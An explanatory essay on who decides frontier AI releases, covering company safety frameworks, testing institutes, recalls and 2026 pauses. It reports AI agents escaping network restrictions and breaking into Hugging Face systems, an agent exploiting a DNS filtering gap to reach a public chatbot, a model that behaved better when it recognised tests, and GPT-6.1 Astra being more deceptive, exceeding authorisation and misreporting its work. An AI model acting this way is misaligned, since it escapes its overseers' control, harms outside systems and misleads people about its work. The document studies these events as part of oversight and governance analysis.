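# Who decides when an AI system is released, and why oversight often comes afterwards

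## What a release decision is and which powers it involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies build these models, and each company must decide whether anyone else may use them, on what terms, and for how long. The power to make these decisions is deployment authority. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a deployment decision as the act of releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. Under the risk-management standards the paper reviews, a company should assess the risks, add protections if the risks are too high, and assess them again. If they are still too high, the company should hold the model back, or recall it if it is already out.

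An AI model can be released to different degrees, though press coverage tends to treat release as a single launch day. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, lists six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. A company usually moves along part of that scale over weeks or months. After training ends, staff start to use the model, followed by outside testers, selected partners and then the public. Sometimes the company later publishes the model itself for anyone to download, and sometimes it withdraws the model. Companies skip and overlap steps, but the order matters because a release becomes harder to undo as it progresses.

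### What a company can still undo at each step

When training ends, the model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored on machines that the company controls. The company has already paid for the training, but no outsider has used the model yet. The company can train the model further, shelve it or delete it. It can also add safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using the model for harm, such as teaching it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

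Internal training and testing can still harm outsiders. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that can use tools to carry out tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, but it could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

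Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Companies increasingly use their most capable models for AI research, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders have little oversight of this. A company can easily switch the model off at this stage, but undoing its work is harder because its code and experiments may already have gone into the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that these internal decisions determine what the public later gets. It notes that a drug company, by comparison, must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before the drug goes on sale. Governments and the public generally get no comparable information about models used internally. The *International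 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also identifies internal systems as the ones outsiders know least about. Hardly anyone outside the company would therefore know of a reason to change course at the stage when doing so is easiest.

The company then lets outside testers, from a government body or a private evaluator, examine the model, often with weakened safeguards so that they can see everything it can do. If they find something bad, the company can delay the launch, retrain the model or add protections without customers knowing. Pre-release review is any check that someone inside or outside the company completes before the model's general release.

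A limited release opens the model to a chosen group of customers or partners. Many are deployers, organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or decisions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting this way, with the model on the provider's own servers, because the provider can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. A small group of users also limits the damage from a flaw that testing missed.

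With general release, any customer or member of the public can use the model, usually still through the company's servers, so the company keeps a good deal of control. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) lists ways a developer might respond to a flaw found at this stage. They range from restricting particular users, through limiting how often people may use the model, which features work and what uses are allowed, to shutting the model down. Shutting it down is a recall, which means withdrawing a released model from some or all users. A recall does not undo past conversations or decisions people made on the model's advice. It can also disrupt businesses that have built on the model and expect it to keep working. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that researchers cannot repeat earlier results when a model changes or disappears.

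Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and nobody can withdraw it. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure in its own right. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators trace a copy, at least until someone defeats them, but they don't allow anyone to withdraw it.

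### Six powers

Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different parties hold these with no structure to connect them. A finer division is useful for release decisions, because refusing to launch a model differs from withdrawing one that millions of people use, and because the people who fund a model have influence over it that the other parties lack. The six resulting powers are to build, fund, check, approve, restrict use and recall.

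| Power | What its holder can do | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Train the model and shape its behaviour | Researchers, under the direction of executives |
| Fund | Supply or refuse money and computing power | Investors; the board and executives decide how to spend it |
| Check | Test the model and report what it can do | The company's researchers; government institutes and private evaluators, mostly by invitation |
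| Approve | Say yes or no to each wider circle of users | Executives, answerable to the board |
| Restrict use | Set terms, block users, switch off features | Executives; deployers within their own products; governments through law |
| Recall | Withdraw the model after release | Executives; deployers for their own products; governments occasionally |

Executives direct or decide in every row except checking, where the company still chooses most of the outsiders who get access. Company procedures differ in how much say they give safety staff and the board, but it is the company that launches the model. Researchers can decline to work on a model, but that doesn't give them the power to hold it back. Investors can factor the danger of a release into what they pay, though Rosenbacke and colleagues think they more often pay for speed. Governments can make rules for their own territory, and they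 have recently become involved in recall as well, with the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Deployers hold a smaller share of the last two powers than the table may suggest. A hospital can remove a model from its own booking system at any time, but it has no say over whether other hospitals keep using the same model.

### Two institutes that check

Organizations that can check an AI system rarely have the power to stop its release. The clearest examples are the two government bodies that do the most to test frontier models before release.

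The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes the scramble the order caused at NASA. Most accounts of the center's work use the older initials.

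By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, so every major American developer was now taking part, all voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the center had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made, according to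 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This suggests that the officials who oversaw testing had been working at some distance from those who made the decisions.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after launch. It is not a regulator, and according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, it cannot impose a decision on any company or government. The technology trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute did not intend its results to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that it described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

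Even testing depends on the consent of others. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, as the company had made clear. By mid-October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that testing of the latest generation was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered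 them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

### Safety testing and ethical review

These bodies test for a narrower set of risks than the word "safety" might suggest. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says its national security evaluations focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Companies concentrate on much the same risks in their own tests. The purpose of this dangerous-capability testing is to establish whether a model could help someone do something terrible. In a bioweapons evaluation, for instance, testers try to find out how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than without it.

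Ethical review means judging whether a system should be released given its effects on people. Suppose a company's new chatbot passes a bioweapons test because it gives an attacker no more help than a library would. The chatbot is also warm, patient and available all night, and many of its users will be lonely teenagers. Ethical reviewers would have to judge whether it will comfort them or lead them to stop calling their friends, and what it will say to one who is in crisis. The bioweapons test doesn't measure any of this, so the company can truthfully announce that its model has passed its safety tests even if nobody has looked into these effects.

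To study the effect on young people, reviewers would have to watch real users over months. They would also need the finished product, including its memory, voice and age checks, because the effect depends on those as much as on the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* observed in 2024 that government institutes mostly test the capabilities of models rather than the particular products that companies build from them. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* warns that the British institute also does not assess what a model will do in a given industry or organisation. That job therefore falls to deployers, who may have neither the staff nor the access to do it.

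Ziosi and colleagues point out that harms such as discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate clearly, even in rough qualitative terms. They also find no settled way to add up different kinds of harm, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that does well on everything else. A reviewer who concluded that the chatbot was harmless in the hands of terrorists but bad for a minority of fifteen-year-olds would have no agreed rule for what to do next. Someone would have to make a moral judgement about how much harm to some users can be justified by the benefit to others.

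Governments have paid some attention to the wider effects. The British AI Safety Institute's original approach to evaluations drew on a government paper that named societal impacts as one of three key areas of risk, and the institute still lists the influence of AI on people's views and autonomy among its research subjects. But researching these effects does not make reviewing them a condition of release. Where no one has reviewed them beforehand, only post-release oversight remains, which includes monitoring, incident reports, investigations, lawsuits and recalls.

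### Who can say no, and at which step?

We can ask whether each of the six powers lets its holder say no, and at which step. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a strict standard for this. The person must be able to stop the system while stopping it still makes a difference, and must answer for failing to do so. Recommending a stop, asking for a delay or publishing concerns does not count. They also want proof, which includes a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, or else an admission that nobody has. Their model is the rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. They conclude that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

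The standard is useful for finding out who has authority, and the steps of release show why it should include timing. A veto over general release can stop a launch the week before it happens but has no effect once the weights are public. However, the standard leaves out influence. CAISI's agreements aim at voluntary improvements to products, and a company that fixes a flaw because a tester found it releases a different model than it otherwise would have, even though no one vetoed the release.

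## How a company approves a release

Each frontier AI company writes its own procedure for approving a release and usually publishes it as a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company tests for and which protections it requires before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, some form of oversight and a plan for updates.

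OpenAI has published enough detail to follow a single model, Astra, through most of its approval procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides what. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets recent laws in California and the European Union, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how deployment decisions work. When the newer document came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

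In August 2026 the company said it would extend that framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that a new version was in preparation. The clauses on who decides therefore date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the reviews added since then.

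### Testing the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to offer to outsiders. It also covers agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance, and older models whose terms of use are about to change significantly, for instance because OpenAI wants to publish the weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies. The group also has a role in most of the later steps.

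Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, using the best tools and settings available, to find out how much an attacker could get out of it. In the biological tests, for example, they check whether the model can help with each of five stages of making and using a weapon, and whether it can do practical tasks such as ordering materials online. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after launch. If the automated tests leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders.

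The company also tests alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. This is harder, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing two models, but less useful for predicting how often either would misbehave after launch.

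### Comparing the results with the thresholds

Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

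A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while one rated Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical-level ability. It based this on several days of internal tests and on the views of experts. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot show otherwise, so it tightened its controls immediately. After more tests, it confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

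These thresholds concern very large harms. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that makes some teenagers lonelier would fall far below that threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower one, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and adds a category for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

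OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. The company had already removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, on the grounds that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep studying persuasion and emotional well-being by other means. OpenAI's procedure therefore leaves much of the checking for manipulation until after release. An influence campaign is easier to spot in real traffic than in a laboratory, but checking after release means that some people will encounter the campaign before anyone at the company does.

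### Safeguards, recommendation and decision

If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one with protections, give evidence of how well the protections work, and estimate the risk that remains. If the worry is that a criminal will use the model to attack a power grid, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses such requests and is hard to trick, that monitoring would catch the criminal in time, or that only trusted customers have access. If the worry is that the model itself will do something harmful, the company could point to the model's training, to supervision of its actions, or to limits on what it can reach.

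OpenAI expects most releases to need few new protections because it can reuse those from earlier releases. Astra needed more, so OpenAI tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of it as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test it.

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

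The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, defined in the framework as "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes the final "go/no-go decisions" and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also act before the group has finished, or without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair, who settles any final decisions the group has to make. It also appoints the members for one-year terms, so an adviser who annoyed the chief executive might not be reappointed.

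The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can "reverse a decision" or order management to take a different course, which allows it to delay or cancel a launch. But the company doesn't need the committee's consent to launch. The committee has to find out about a problem and step in, and it relies largely on management for information.

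After the decision, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may summarise or leave out sensitive parts. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, and report suspected breaches of the framework. These measures make it harder for management to overrule the group without staff noticing, but they don't add another approval step.

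Astra went out in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, about a month after OpenAI first said that it might be Critical.

### Reviews before staff use and safety cases

The 2025 procedure focuses on the time just before outsiders get a model. That left a gap, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, when no release was under discussion. By November 2026 OpenAI had set out three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release. A model now needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

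The protections change as a model moves from research into use. During research, the company cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees and customers who use the model for real work need it to reach other systems, so more then depends on its alignment and on controls over what it may do. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The rule for launches is stricter, because the group reviews every release that the Preparedness Framework covers.

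OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long relied on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors, and said it was still writing the framework for them.

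The practical advantage of a safety case is that its writers have to state their assumptions. If one turns out to be false, everyone can see which conclusion no longer holds. OpenAI had an example of this in its own training runs in September.

### How other companies divide the decision

OpenAI's main American competitors divide the same decision differently. The table compares OpenAI's rules with four policies as they stood in 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

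| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Can a competitor's release loosen the requirements? | Who may amend the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The CEO or a delegate | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Yes, if OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor | Management, after a recommendation from the advisory group |
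| Anthropic | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No express veto; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before it takes effect | Yes, if Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | A company governance body | Not specified | Yes, adoption may depend on what other companies do | The company |
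| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | In effect, because the test is what the model would uniquely make possible | The company |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear | The company |

Anthropic gave its board the firmest role in changing the rules, and OpenAI gave its board the clearest power over a single launch. Wherever a policy identifies the decision-maker, it is someone inside the company, and most of the evidence also comes from inside. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place within the companies that build the models, even as those companies called for independent assessments.

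The column on competitors rests on the argument that if another company has already released an equally dangerous model with weak protections, holding back a second one prevents little extra harm. But every company can reason this way about the others, and then the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI tries to prevent this by setting conditions for loosening its own safeguards. It must confirm rigorously that the competitor has released such a model, find that looser safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is loosening them, and keep them stricter than the competitor's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

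### When companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic instead gave access to selected partners, among them large technology companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had similar tools.

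Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so management used its own judgement. The company set no end date for the restriction. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to release models of this kind more widely once the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September affected training as well as release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the systems that isolate them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, until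 smaller runs could provide more evidence that the safeguards worked and the models were aligned.

The announcement does not say who ordered the pause or mention the advisory group or the board committee. The research teams could resume work on a project once the project met the new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that this would take "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company also accepted that monitoring would keep using extra computing power, which it estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models used to run.

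The September pause began with a training exercise on the 20th, in which an AI agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web and no live internet. Its searches failed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent then found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which computers use to look up web addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. It first sent a question about the capital of France, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more.

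OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In an explanation quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had failed, so OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested the system. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

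OpenAI resumed its other training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI again presented the pause as the company's decision, without naming who made it.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November, after the confusion over stopping the run. Every research job has an identification number, and the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before it produces any output. If a person or a monitoring system orders a job to stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. A job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case. This system is close to the proof that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, because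 others can time how long a job takes to stop. However, it applies to research, and OpenAI has separate systems for withdrawing models from customers.

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

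*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that researchers had raised the concerns during testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may be right, and that limits how much the case proves. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risk, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to pull it. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the safety staff wanted to hold back.

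### Is a company bound by a rule it can change?

The obvious objection is that a company isn't really bound by a rule it writes, applies and amends itself. If the rule becomes inconvenient, the company can reinterpret it, accept the remaining risk or issue a new version.

The wording of the Preparedness Framework gives the objection some support. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. When the current version appeared in 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its clearer structure but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not say how certain the company has to be that the safeguards work. As with launches, the advisory group recommends amendments and management decides. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company presents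 material changes to the board committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect.

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By 7 August 2026, it could not rule out that its model Astra had done so, and it had not yet updated the framework. The company paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and allowed other work to continue. This may well have complied with the rule, since OpenAI had by then specified stricter controls. But OpenAI designed those controls, judged them strict enough and decided which projects met them, all within a few weeks and while a major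 product was waiting. Under the framework, outsiders could not appeal any of these decisions.

Anthropic's original safety policy included a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. The argument may be correct, but any company would make it when a promise became hard to keep, which is when a binding promise is meant to hold.

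The companies can reasonably reply that they know their models best, and that the science changes so fast that a fixed rule would soon require the wrong tests. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" for this reason, and the August changes made its rules stricter. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* quotes Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, who thinks it reasonable for developers to run their own safety evaluations because they are often best placed to understand their models. He also sees an inherent tension in a company certifying that its own product is safe.

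The companies can also point to what they have done. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow down its releases, and within two months it has held back a finished model and stopped expensive training. A company that didn't take its safety rules seriously would be unlikely to do this. A published rule also has some influence even if nobody can enforce it, because employees, journalists and customers can compare it with what the company does. For example, the clause on competitors allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, but OpenAI has promised to say so if it does.

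The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the rules have no effect. They gave staff an agreed point at which to raise the alarm about Astra, and they committed management to a public position before it knew which model would be affected. But the objection is right that the company makes the final decision. Every hold in 2026 described here began when a company decided that its own evidence was worrying enough, and the company also set the conditions for ending it. That works as long as managers want to be careful and are able to be. It offers little protection when managers have convinced themselves that a risky model is safe, which is when outsiders would most want someone else to be able to block the release.

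According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to let evaluators from four organisations work inside the company, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The evaluators will be able to check some of the evidence that management relies on.

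## What researchers, safety staff and outside evaluators can do

The people who test a model usually know more about its faults than the executives who approve it. OpenAI's researchers warned about GPT-6.1 Astra and management cancelled the launch, but the researchers had no power to cancel it themselves. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same position. They can find a problem and, within limits, tell the public about it, but the company decides what to do.

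### Objecting from inside

Most safety staff influence a release by writing the test reports. An executive who launches a model despite a clear written warning may later have to explain that decision to the board or a court, which gives executives some reason to take the reports seriously. The reports have less influence on an executive who is more optimistic about the same results.

An employee who thinks management has misread them can object internally. OpenAI has a written policy for raising concerns, which it expanded in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for these companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so that employees know the rules before they need to complain. OpenAI's policy lists giving confidential information to third parties and leaking to the media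 as examples of misconduct. An objection may also reach the board, whose safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI.

Complaints procedures work best when someone has broken a rule. If an employee thinks a permitted launch is a mistake, management can overrule them and usually does. The employee can then refuse to work on the model, but one refusal rarely causes a long delay because the company can reassign the work. It would be harder to replace a whole team that refused, but the team's members would have to agree among themselves and risk losing their jobs.

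The law protects some disclosures to outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The act does not protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large harms, so it would not include a chatbot that makes teenagers lonelier.

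OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 after they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Sam Altman had already publicly promised such access, and nobody had a good answer.

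### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic in September 2026 and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026). When he left, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry.

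Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not accuse either company of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

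Coxon proposed coordination and suggested that avoiding a global race might require costly measures, including a temporary ban on improving what models can do, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He had already joined more than 1,000 AI researchers in signing a statement asking governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

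Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two agreed about much of the danger, but Hubinger stayed, keeping his access to the models and his say in how the company studies them. Coxon gave those up by leaving, but no longer had to help build something he thought reckless.

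On 12 September, a few days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Coxon's resignation may have played a part, but there had been plenty of other pressure. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's promise to the alarm that had been building for weeks over the Hugging Face attack.

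Coxon may have helped to bring in more scrutiny, but the work he objected to continued, and there is little sign that Anthropic slowed down. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

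### Are ethics staff consulted too late?

Two studies from 2023 looked at people who raise ethical concerns in technology companies. Both came out before most AI companies had published a safety framework, so they describe an earlier period.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. Their companies had ethics policies, but what teams did often had little connection with them. The interviewees described three obstacles. Their companies were organised around product launches, which made it hard to prioritise ethics. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethics workers could not easily count the harms they prevented. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to find out what was being built and to persuade anyone to change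 it. People who raised problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what worried them about their work and what they did about it. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents and well beyond the big technology companies. Some worried about simple bugs, others about military uses or surveillance, and a few about whether their industry should exist at all. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their livelihoods or because their organisation's incentives worked against them.

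Ali and colleagues' account of launches makes it likely that some ethics staff were consulted late, since a team working towards a fixed date has reason to put off a conversation that might delay the launch. But neither study measured when ethics staff were first consulted, and interviews with volunteers cannot show how common late consultation is. Widder and colleagues' findings suggest that earlier consultation might not be enough, because many of the engineers in their study could see the problem while the product was being built but had no authority to fix it.

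The events of 2026 fit that second explanation better. Coxon worked on the earliest stage of training, so he did not arrive late.

### How evaluators got inside

Outsiders have tested frontier models before release for several years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of risks such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models that METR has published since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can test without permission because their weights are published. Evaluators can test a closed model before launch only if the developer invites them to.

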